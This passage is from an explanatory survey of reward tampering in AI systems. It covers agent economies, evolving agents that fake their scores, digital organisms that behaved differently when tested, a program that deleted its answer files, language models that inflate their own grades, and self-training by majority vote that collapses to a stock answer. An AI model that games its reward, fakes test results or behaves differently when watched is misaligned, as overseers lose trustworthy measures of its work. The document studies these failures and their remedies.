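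Sharing the reward creates no extra money, but the Closer pays 9 and gets back only 5, so it will go broke unless it bids less. If there are nine Idlers, its share falls to 1, and it can't pay the Stacker even the 2 that the Stacker spent at the start. All the useful agents then disappear, although each was doing its job well.

Baum and Durdanovic argue that a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the world pays to the whole system, provided that everything has an owner, trades are voluntary and neither create nor destroy money, and agents accept only profitable deals. But agents in Hayek start as random code and make many bad deals. Baum and Durdanovic hoped that better agents would exploit the bad traders until they went broke.

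### What the economy learned

The main test was Blocks World, a standard family of block-stacking puzzles. This version has four stacks of coloured blocks. One is a template, and the agents have to rearrange the other three, moving only the top block of a stack, until one of them matches it. The world gives no reward until an agent declares the task done. If the match is correct, the reward equals the template's height.

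Hayek's best run solved almost 90% of problems with three-colour templates 200 blocks high. The run took about a week on a 1990s desktop computer, but the trained system then solved new problems in a few seconds. Other methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried, including genetic programming and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, never got beyond eight blocks.

The population had divided the work among roughly a thousand agents. A few removed wrongly placed blocks, most added correct ones, and a few declared the task done. Their bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the agent that made the most progress usually won the auction. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a single problem, and only the last received any reward from the world.

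These agents used a built-in function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, Hayek handled templates of about 50 blocks. The neural network handled eight blocks with the function and four without it, so the function does not explain the whole difference between the two systems. The comparison still depends on how well Baum and Durdanovic tuned the rival methods. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), an earlier version of Hayek solved Blocks World problems of any size, but only when it was also rewarded for partial progress.

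Hayek did less well on other puzzles. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving. In Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across several runs, but at most nine in any one run.

### What happened without the rules

Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions that broke the rules. Whenever agents could gain money that no one else had lost, they quickly came to depend on it, and cooperation on the blocks disappeared. Bugs in the code caused this more than once. When the tax on computation took too much money out, the economy also collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

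One way of breaking conservation was to give new agents money from outside instead of from their parents. This probably gave the older agents a steady supply of new agents to exploit. A new agent that bids too much for a worthless state transfers its capital to the seller. If its parent provided the capital, the parent's family bears the loss, and agents that overbid become rarer. Outside money removes that loss, so new agents that overbid keep arriving.

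Miller and Drexler describe a similar pattern in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Programs that always cheated became more common while there were many others that never retaliated. Without free capital to keep supplying new victims, they used up the ones they had and then lost to programs that answered cheating with cheating.

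To test property rights, Baum and Durdanovic replaced the ordinary auction with a lottery in which an agent's chance of winning was proportional to its bid. An owner could no longer be sure of keeping the world or of getting the best price for it. If the Closer bids 9 and an Idler bids 1, the Idler wins one time in ten. It then pays the Stacker 1 and can later sell the world to the Closer for 9. Under these rules Hayek never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

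Freeloading may not be the only cause of that large drop. In a lottery with a thousand entrants, the agent with the best plan will often lose, so a solution that needs hundreds of good moves in a row is likely to fail even if every agent is honest. The evidence on conservation is more directly relevant to parasites, but Baum and Durdanovic describe it in a few sentences and give no figures.

### Paying the discoverer

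Hayek also had a legitimate version of what H59 did. In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic added agents whose only job was to create other agents. Each creator received a share of its creations' profits and passed part of that share to its own creator. The surrounding program recorded which agent had created which, so an agent could not add its name to a success afterwards. Because the share came out of profits, a creator earned nothing from useless agents.

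After a week, this version did 30% to 50% better than a control in which the machine replaced whatever the creators made with a random mutation, so the creators had evidently learned something about making good agents. But they used so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler Hayek without them. Paying for discovery in this way seems to have removed the reward for false credit.

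Researchers still use the idea of an economy of agents. *Economy of Minds*, by Qi, Qu and colleagues, describes a recent system in which agents bid for control, pay one another and evolve through selection, with no central program directing them.

### The ledger and the outside payment

Hayek's rules hold only if agents cannot change the record of who has how much money. The agents in Blocks World could do arithmetic, test conditions and repeat steps, but their only commands for dealing with the world were to look at a block, pick one up, put one down and declare the task done. None of these commands could change that record. In that respect, Hayek has a protected meta-level, as Eurisko did. Hayek's improves on Lenat's because it contains only rules about payment and leaves the agents free to evolve their own judgements about which moves are good.

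An agent that could write to the ledger could credit itself as H59 did, but with more power. It could give itself enough money to win every auction, never go broke and produce a child each time the machine allowed it. Its children would inherit this ability, and conservation of money would then constrain only the agents that didn't write to the ledger.

The reward paid from outside the economy is the other weak point. Hayek's agents were not allowed to touch the template stack. Suppose they had been, and the world still paid according to the template's original height. An agent could then clear both the template and the stack meant to match it, and declare the task done because two empty stacks match. If the reward were 10, this agent could pay 9 for the unsolved problem, for which the Stacker pays only 2. The economy would fill up with agents that clear the template, even though every trade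 was voluntary and no agent created money.

Eurisko's tournament fleets show that the outside payment can also reward the wrong designs without any tampering. Under the rules of the war game, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat did not mind this loophole because he wanted to win the tournament, but he acknowledged that few of the program's findings would apply to real ships. A navy that paid for designs according to their tournament results would have bought ships designed to exploit the game's rules. People make a similar mistake when they reward evolved programs for passing a test that the programs have learned to exploit.

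Miller and Drexler accept that their markets would suffer from fraud. A general rule against fraud would have to cover every promise one program could make to another, in every language the programs might invent, so they leave it to buyers to be careful. In Blocks World, the only buyer outside the economy was the code that compared two stacks of blocks.

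## Evolutionary algorithms in worlds where the score can be changed

Hayek's agents could not change the template they had to copy or the code that rewarded them. *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (Nilsen, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, studies evolving agents that can alter their own score. Nilsen evolved small neural networks in two simulated worlds, using four algorithms that differ in how they choose which networks to copy. The algorithm that chose only by score lost the agents that did the task properly. Algorithms that favoured unusual behaviour often kept some of these agents, though tampering agents usually outnumbered them.

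### Two grids with a hidden score

DeepMind designed both worlds to test for safety problems. In each, an agent moves around a grid for 100 steps before the grid resets. The agent's network takes the state of the grid as input and picks one of four moves. An agent can inherit a tendency to tamper, but the reset undoes any tampering, so each agent has to do it again itself every time.

Rocks and Diamonds resembles the grid in which Everitt and colleagues' agent pushed objects into a goal area, except that here the settings start out right. The agent earns 1 point per step while the only diamond is in the goal area, and loses 1 point per step for each of the three rocks there. Stepping on one tile reverses the sign of the diamond's reward, and stepping on another does the same for the rocks. The best plan that doesn't change either sign is to push the diamond in and leave the rocks out, which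 earns 93. The highest possible reward is 300, which an agent gets by reversing the sign for rocks and then pushing in all three along with the diamond.

In Tomato Watering, the agent waters a dry plant by walking onto it, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns 0.02 per step for each plant that looks watered to it. When it stands on one particular tile, every plant looks watered. Walking straight to that tile and staying there earns about 54, whereas agents trained to water the plants score around 15.

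Nilsen also gave each agent a safety score, which values diamonds and rocks as the designer originally did and counts only plants that are actually watered. Neither the agents nor the algorithms had access to it. An honest agent's safety score equals its reward. The agent with 300 points in Rocks and Diamonds got at most 93 of them from the diamond, so at least 207 came from rocks. The safety score subtracts the rock points, so it is −114 or lower.

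### Four ways of choosing parents

The four algorithms link an agent's score to the number of copies it leaves in different ways.

NEAT, a standard method for evolving neural networks, favours the networks that get the most reward, whether they get it by doing the task or by faking the score. It sorts networks into species by how similar their structures are and makes members of a species share their score, so that one species cannot easily take over. The top few in each species survive, and new offspring replace most of the rest.

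Novelty search does not use reward. It describes each agent's behaviour as a list of numbers and favours agents whose lists differ most from those of their 15 nearest neighbours.

Novelty search with local competition keeps an agent if its behaviour is new enough, or if it scores higher than the agents that behave most like it.

MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells and keeps the agent with the most reward in each cell. It picks parents at random from the occupied cells, so an honest agent with 93 points is as likely to breed as a tamperer with 300. The honest agent loses its place only if another agent in the same cell earns more.

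All of these except NEAT need a measure of behaviour, and Nilsen tried two kinds. In Rocks and Diamonds, the task-specific measure records where the diamond and the rocks end up. In Tomato Watering, it records how many plants the agent watered and how many different squares it visited. The generic measure requires no knowledge of the task and compares the agents' lists of 100 moves. MAP-Elites cannot handle that many dimensions, so its generic version counts how often the agent moved in each of the four directions.

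### Which populations kept an honest agent

Nilsen ran each algorithm ten times, with a million evaluations per run. With NEAT in Rocks and Diamonds, rewards rose while the best safety score in the population fell to 0 and the average fell to about −50. Most of the final agents did badly on both reward and safety, probably because mutations often break a working network, but the agents with the highest rewards had low safety scores. In Tomato Watering, NEAT never found an agent that watered the plants well.

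The other three did better. The table gives the best safety score in the final population, as the median of the ten runs.

| Algorithm | Rocks and Diamonds, task-specific | Rocks and Diamonds, generic | Tomato Watering, task-specific | Tomato Watering, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 93 | 0 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| Novelty search with local competition | 93 | 93 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| MAP-Elites | 93 | 93 | 13.5 | 11.7 |

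With the task-specific measure in Rocks and Diamonds, MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition each had an agent with the perfect score of 93 at the end of all ten runs. Plain novelty search usually did too, although some runs lost it for a while. With the generic measure, Nilsen's test statistics imply that MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition each kept a perfect agent in eight of ten runs.

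Plain novelty search failed with the generic measure. It ignores reward, so agents gain no advantage by faking reward, but they also gain none by doing the task. Nothing therefore steers the search towards the useful lists of moves among the 4¹⁰⁰ possible ones, most of which achieve nothing.

An agent in the tomato world can apparently score about 8 with hardly any watering, because some plants start out watered and take time to dry. Under the generic measure, all the final agents from local competition were close to the maximum faked reward, yet the best of them still had a median safety score of 8.3. So the scores above 13 are probably evidence of real watering, but the 8.9 from novelty search may not be.

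Tampering was also much easier to discover in this world. Every algorithm that used reward found the highest faked reward within the first 100 evaluations. NEAT starts with 200 random networks, so its starting networks already included a perfect tamperer. In Rocks and Diamonds, by contrast, the best tampering takes more skill than the intended task, because the agent has to push four objects instead of one.

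Nilsen suggests that when tampering is easy, there is little pressure to evolve the abilities needed to actually water the plants. This is plausible, but the plants also dry out at random, which makes watering them harder to learn and to score reliably. Two worlds are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### How diversity protects an honest agent

Suppose a process copies agents in proportion to their reward, and offspring behave like their parents. If one tamperer gets 300 points and 199 honest agents get 93 each, the tamperer's descendants will make up 64% of the population after five generations. NEAT does not copy agents in exact proportion to reward, but it also favors those with higher reward.

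MAP-Elites with the task-specific measure avoids this because the two agents leave the rocks in different places, so they occupy different cells. An agent that keeps every rock out of the goal area gains nothing by reversing the sign for rocks, and it loses time on the detour to the tile. The honest agent can therefore keep its cell on the basis of reward alone. The number of tamperers depends on how many cells they can win, so a larger faked reward helps them only if it wins another cell.

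The generic measure gives weaker protection in Tomato Watering because it can count two agents as different for making different moves on the way to the tile, even though both end up faking. This is how local competition filled its final populations with tamperers in all ten runs while preserving plenty of diversity in their moves.

The task-specific measure records whether anybody watered the plants, because Nilsen took that number directly from the simulation. This comes close to giving the algorithm the safety score, and he concedes that the measure may be unrealistically specific. Part of the protection therefore comes from a second measurement that the agent cannot fake. But this does not explain the results with a generic measure in Rocks and Diamonds, where diversity in the moves alone was usually enough to keep a perfect agent.

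Agents might also be able to alter the second measurement. Nilsen points out that an agent able to rewrite its reward function might also be able to rewrite the record of its behaviour, and could then do whatever brought the most reward and still count as novel. Even without such access, a measure of diversity can be easy to exploit. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a language model trained only to give varied answers can get credit for irrelevant or malformed ones, so the paper's training method gives credit for diversity only above a threshold of quality.

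### Kept but not favoured

Honest agents survived in Rocks and Diamonds under MAP-Elites and local competition, but the average reward rose throughout the runs while the average safety score fell. By the end, the largest groups of agents had high rewards and low safety scores. A user who picked the agent with the most reward would have picked a tamperer.

Someone who can recognise tampering could instead check the agents in order of reward, starting with the highest, until they found one that doesn't tamper. This would take less effort than evolving a new population, but it only works if the tampering is visible, and in a complicated task it may not be. A population with a few agents that don't tamper is much better than one with none, but the user still has to identify them, which is the hard part of the problem.

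Building a test for tampering into the selection criterion, even a reliable one, risks selecting agents that pass the test without being honest. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports an example from an evolutionary search over the software that surrounds a coding model. One variant achieved perfect scores for both working code and security on the 30 tasks used in the search, but its code was still insecure. The proposed remedy is to judge security on tasks not used in the search.

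### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

The best example of evolution defeating a test is older and involves much simpler programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. It contains the 32 most striking anecdotes from 90 submissions, so it is good evidence that such surprises happen but weak evidence of how often.

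Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. These digital organisms could run faster, and so copy themselves faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to keep the replication rate constant so he could study the effects of mutation separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, he deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

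Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The test removed only fast replicators, so organisms that stopped replicating during it passed and could then copy themselves quickly in the main environment.

He changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, so the organisms could not tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterward.

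This gamble can be worthwhile because the mutant takes the test once, while its descendants benefit in every generation. Suppose the descendants of a mutant that passes leave 1.2 times as many copies per generation as their rivals. Half the mutants die in the test, but after four generations the mutation is slightly ahead on average, because 0.5 × 1.2⁴ is about 1.04. These numbers are illustrative, and further mutations would bring further tests, which would slow the spread.

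Ofria's final solution was to track replication rates along each line of descent and delete, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because he was now measuring replication in the environment where it mattered, so an organism could not gain by behaving differently somewhere else.

The organisms faked a low number instead of a high one, so this is not wireheading in the usual sense. But it shows how little an agent can lose by faking only during a test. An agent on the tomato tile has to give up watering to fake, whereas Ofria's organisms lost nothing by pausing in the test environment, so the fitness lost by faking (s in the mutation–selection formula) was close to zero. Faking also gave them a large advantage, because the test removed fast replicators that did not fake.

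### A fake that benefits everyone

Two other episodes in the collection come from GenProg, a program that evolves changes to the code of faulty software to repair it. In one, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. The trick raises the score of only the program that uses it, so that program leaves more offspring than its rivals.

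In the other trial, GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With no answers left to compare against, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that program and all the other programs.

This is much closer to setting one's own reward to the maximum, but it affects selection very differently. Every program had the same score while the files were missing, so selection could not favour the program that deleted them. The selection term in Price's equation was zero for every characteristic, including the ability to do the task. The population would have drifted at random, and mutations would gradually have damaged whatever working code it had.

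A faked score that all programs share is harmful even though it doesn't help the program that tampered to spread. In GenProg, it also made the problem easier to notice, because many programs suddenly got perfect scores at once. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced working repairs after the researchers changed its scoring or forbade certain actions.

### Evolution without a score

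A more radical way to prevent agents from faking their score is to remove the score. In *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) placed organisms, each a small neural network, in a row of cells. At each step, every organism has some chance of putting a mutated copy of itself into an empty neighbouring cell. An organism dies when it meets a condition set by the experimenters. Nothing ranks the organisms, but those that live longer have more opportunities to replicate.

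In the simplest task, each organism had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died if the pole tipped too far. The row had 32 cells. The first 200 organisms survived for about 100 steps on average. After about 300 organisms had lived, one appeared that never let the pole fall, and its descendants soon filled the row.

In Pong, an organism died when it let the ball past. The organisms found a paddle position from which the computer opponent always returned the ball to the same place, so the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ended the game and the organism's life. The organisms shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire.

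In one version of a boxing game, an organism died if its opponent took the lead, so boxers that landed punches quickly did best at first. But the bout also ended as soon as either boxer reached 100 points. More cautious organisms, which scored only when they needed to and otherwise ran down the clock, lived longer and gradually replaced the quick winners.

None of these games had a reward to fake, and an organism cannot fake its own survival when survival decides how many copies it leaves. The organisms still found ways to avoid what a person would regard as the point of the game. Removing the score eliminates any mismatch between the score and the selection criterion, but it does not make the selection criterion match what the designer wants.

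The endless rally may also be very hard to displace. If every cell contains an organism that never dies, no cell becomes free for a better Pong player to be born in. Wireheaders filled nine in ten places in a full world for the same reason, although the rallying organisms are not wireheading and had to play well enough to reach an endless rally.

Schmidgall and Hays got more useful behaviour by making the organisms earn food. In the new version of Pong, an organism starved unless it scored points at regular intervals, and the population found a position from which it could score without ever losing a point. In BattleZone, a tank game, organisms without a food requirement drove aimlessly and avoided the enemy. When organisms had to destroy enemy vehicles to eat, the one that resulted destroyed a median of 102 over its five lives, comparable to many of the best results from systems trained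 on the score.

Food did not remove every shortcut. A robot arm that had to touch a series of targets learned to whirl through all the possible target positions. It returned to slow, precise movements when moving used up energy. Schmidgall and Hays mostly describe the first solution they obtained for each task, and some environments did not work at all, so these results show what self-replication can produce but not how reliably it does so.

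The food requirement also brings back a number that an organism might tamper with, because the simulation records each organism's energy and kills the organism when it runs out. None of these organisms could change the record, but one that could would spread for the same reason as a Hayek agent with access to the ledger. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studies a related weakness in agents with evolved or searched reward functions. It gives them a reset action that changes the level of need their reward function takes as input.

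## Learners that grade or satisfy themselves

Reinforcement learning copies behaviour within a single agent, rather than copying whole agents as evolution does. Training makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than usual and less likely if it earned less, so the reward is also the selection criterion. If the learner can set its own reward, training reinforces the actions that raise it. Being able to write a grade, press a button or agree with itself may be enough, even if the learner can't access the code of its reward.

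### A model that marks its own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting first prove a condition under which faking beats working. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action brings a reward of 1 in every state and is always available, while working brings at most r per step on average, where r is less than 1. With a discount of γ, an agent that always fakes collects

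1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

If the agent works for one step and then does the best it can, it collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Faking is therefore better by at least 1 − r, however far ahead the agent looks. Ring and Orseau's inequality for the delusion box gives the same result for an agent that is certain the box exists.

The proof assumes that faking has no consequences. Suppose people switch off an agent one step after they see it faking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the faker collects 1 in total, while a worker earning 0.2 per step collects 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

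Africa and Ting then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. An automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary scored the summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three set-ups:

- In Control, the model gives an answer and an outside check sets the reward.
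- In Honest, the model also grades its answer between 0 and 1, but the outside check still sets the reward.
- In Selfgrade, the model's grade is the reward.

With Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, reward in Selfgrade rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade in Selfgrade was about 0.92 higher than the average accuracy.

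Training adjusted the answer and the grade together, so it reinforced any answer that came before a high grade, whether or not the answer was good. This pushed the model towards giving itself full marks. The method compares each reward with a running average of recent ones. Once the model always gives itself full marks, the average rises to equal the reward, and training no longer pushes the answers or the grades to change, so full marks are a stable state.

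Separating the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation but did not always eliminate it. In the Honest set-up, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, although they showed little or no inflation on arithmetic and film reviews. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did not correct overly generous grades. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so the extra inflation in Selfgrade came from letting the grade set the reward.

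Africa and Ting suggest that grade inflation was worst in summarisation because the task is ambiguous, which makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive. But part of the difference arises because less accurate models have more room to overrate themselves. A model that is right 5% of the time can overrate itself by up to 0.95, while one that is right 75% of the time can do so by at most 0.25.

Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting think capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward. But a correct answer earned no reward in Selfgrade, so it seems more likely that the model already knew single-digit arithmetic and training happened not to damage that ability. The runs were short, the two models were fairly small, and the way to inflate grades was unusually simple.

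### A button that satisfies every need

One possible safeguard is to limit how much an agent can ever gain by faking. Metoyer tested this in a preprint, using a reward modelled on hunger. The agents were small neural networks in two grid worlds, DoorKey and KeyCorridor. In both, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal in DoorKey or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor.

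Each agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. A need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step until the agent relieves it. The total drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent gains reward equal to the fall in D, or loses reward if D has risen. It also earns a task reward of nearly 1 for solving the task quickly.

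Over an episode of t steps, the satisfaction rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ.

When the rewards are added up, every drive except the first and last cancels. The last drive cannot be below 0, so the total reward cannot exceed 0.75. An agent that lets its needs grow and then relieves them only regains the reward it lost. Discounting does not raise the cap, because each rise in drive comes before the relief and so counts for more.

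Metoyer then turned an action that normally does nothing into a button that resets all three needs to zero. The cap still applies, because pressing the button only lowers the drive to a value it could have had anyway.

| Task | Runs solved without the button | Runs solved with the button |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The DoorKey figures combine two rates of need growth and two versions of the training algorithm. With the standard version and needs growing by 1/160 per step, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and one of 20 with it. When Metoyer removed the satisfaction reward, 11 of 20 succeeded. The reward therefore helped the agents learn unless they could give it to themselves, in which case they did worse than with no satisfaction reward.

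### Giving up was not the best plan

Unlike Africa and Ting's models, Metoyer's agents did not do what their reward favoured. An agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the button, while one that presses once at the start and then finishes gets most of that satisfaction plus the task reward.

To check this, Metoyer worked out good solutions for 200 layouts of each world after the experiments. With the settings used for training with the button, pressing it once or twice and then finishing the task always gave a discounted return of at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7. A perfect planner would have pressed the button and solved the task.

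This check assumed that the planner could see the whole grid, but the agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. Their limited view probably does not explain the failure, because agents with the same view usually solved the task when they had no button.

The agents chose among their seven actions almost at random, rather than pressing the button compulsively as Olds's rats pressed their lever. When their needs grew at the slower rate, they pressed the button on 6–10% of steps, less often than chance, and at the faster rate on 19–27%. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum satisfaction reward.

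The failed runs typically first reached the goal by chance, after about 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal but later failed, only seven had partly learned the task before failing.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A random agent with a button already keeps its needs low, so it starts close to the satisfaction cap. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. If this is right, the trivial solution was hardly an attractor, because the agents began near it and never left.

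The result comes from one learning algorithm with almost fixed settings. Metoyer did not vary the bonus for random behaviour, which could matter a lot for agents that end up behaving randomly.

### A price on the button

Charging the agent for each press restored the task. These runs used DoorKey, with needs growing by 1/160 per step.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
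|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

Before the runs, Metoyer predicted that a charge of 0.1 would fail and that only three of 20 agents would solve the task. All 20 solved it, although they learned more slowly than agents with no button.

A rough calculation suggests why a penalty of 0.1 was enough. If an agent presses the button and then waits k steps, each need grows to k/160, so pressing again reduces the drive by about 3 × (k/160)². With a penalty of 0.01, the agents pressed about once every 23 steps, and a press after 23 steps reduces the drive by about 0.06, six times the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent has to wait about 29 steps before the reduction matches the penalty, and a good agent has usually reached the goal by then.

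The first press of an episode can still relieve 0.75, and seven of the 20 runs at a charge of 0.1 kept pressing at least once per episode while also solving the task. So the charge only had to make constant tampering unprofitable, and could leave some tampering in place.

Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified version of DoorKey, a perfect planner would stop pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeded about 0.011. A small penalty is enough because finishing the task relieves some of the same needs anyway, so the button mainly brings the relief forward. It is unclear whether the learner needed a larger penalty than the planner, because Metoyer did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

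The penalty must also be unavoidable. Metoyer's program recorded every press and subtracted the penalty. In a real system, someone would have to detect the tampering first, so an agent that could hide it would avoid the penalty.

### Training on agreement

Language models can also produce their own reward without grading their answers. One popular method samples many answers to the same question and treats the most common one as correct. This method needs no answer key, which is useful where people do not know the answers, and the majority answer is usually more accurate than a single one.

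In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 14 of the 32 solutions answer 12, ten answer 15 and the rest are scattered. Training compares each solution's reward with the average of the other 31, so each "12" gets a push of 1 − 13/31 = 0.58 and every other solution gets −14/31 = −0.45. The pushes are the same whether the right answer is 12 or 15. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this kind of reward drives the model's most likely answer to probability 1, even if that answer is wrong.

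On two sets of problems, the method raised the model's scores on separate tests about as much as training with real answers did. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the scores rose at a similar rate at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed just as the model's reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent words and then the answer 1.

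Answering 1 to everything is a trivial solution, since the model always agrees with itself without having to read the question. It is also stable, because when all 32 answers match, each has the same reward as the average of the others, so the vote does not push the model to change. The only remaining push comes from a weak penalty for drifting from the original model.

A model may give the stock answer even when it can still work out the correct one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. The vote counted only final answers, so the reasoning before them had no effect on it.

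Rewarding a model for confidence has a similar effect. A common measure, self-certainty, is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token (a word or word fragment). *Two is better than one* (2026) found that training on self-certainty alone reduced the model's output to templates of about 100 tokens.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards based on agreement or confidence and found the same rise and fall with all of them. They argue that these methods strengthen the preferences a model already has, which helps if the model is usually right when it is confident. The timing of the collapse depended much more on the model than on the method or settings.

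### Why wrong votes can still teach

Voting strengthens only the model's favourite answer to each problem, yet the model can also get better at problems where that answer is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the updates from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest comes from the other problems in the batch.

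Wrong votes therefore do little harm if their errors point in different directions. Suppose a faulty marker flips each mark, 0 or 1, with probability ε. A true mark of r then becomes, on average,

r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

When a fraction ε of marks is flipped, the expected reward includes a constant ε, which training removes by subtracting the average reward. The remaining update points in the right direction but is 1 − 2ε times its proper size. With 30% of marks flipped, it is 40% of its proper size.

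Wilson and colleagues used five models to compare the training updates produced by scoring the same solutions against majority votes and against the correct answers. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. On 82% of 76 problems where one model's majority answer was wrong, the combined update from the votes still made right answers more likely.

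Errors with a common pattern did much more damage than the same number of random ones. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the marks of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, training no longer pushed the model in the right direction. A stock answer is probably the extreme case, because the model then makes the same error on every problem.

This account fits the early success of voting and suggests why that success may not last. Wilson and colleagues warn that the match holds only for the models at the time they were measured. Training on real answers still did better over a full run.

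### What delayed the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three conditions under which the model did not collapse during the experiment.

The most direct remedy was to take the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, which made training much more stable and gave results about as good. The frozen votes were often wrong, but the learner could no longer change them, so answering 1 to everything would have earned reward only where the original model had voted for 1. Like Africa and Ting's Honest set-up, this works because the model's own output no longer decides its reward.

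Training on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for three passes through the data. The model's reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so faking could add little more. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still cause a collapse.

Very small sets of problems were also safe. On a test of 30 problems, the model settled on one answer per problem and then stopped changing, with its accuracy intact. Always giving the same answer to a particular problem is much less harmful than giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat et al. suspect that a steady supply of new problems pushes the model towards one answer for everything, because that is the only way it can agree with itself on problems it has not seen. He et al. also found that small sets prevented collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong.

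Other remedies make the trivial solution harder to reach but do not remove it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a penalty for drifting from the original model slowed the decline under a self-certainty reward but did not fully prevent it. Sampling more solutions per problem did not help.

*Two is better than one* combines self-certainty with voting and claims that this avoids collapse. But a model that gave the same answer to every question with complete confidence would score highly on both measures, so combining them still rewards this trivial solution.

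*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes two more safeguards. Co-Rewarding also checks for agreement between related questions and uses a teacher model that changes slowly. TTRL-Guard monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. The survey notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

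He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In their early tests, a model trained to verify its own solutions to such tasks kept improving without the usual collapse.

### Language models in the safety grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of DeepMind's safety grids, including the tomato world that Nilsen used. They compared the observed reward with a hidden score that measured how well the models did what the designer wanted.

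Without training on the grids, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.3 in the tomato world and a hidden score of 3.4. The gap looks like tampering, but the prompts did not explain the goal or the reward, so the model may have stepped on the tampering tile by accident.

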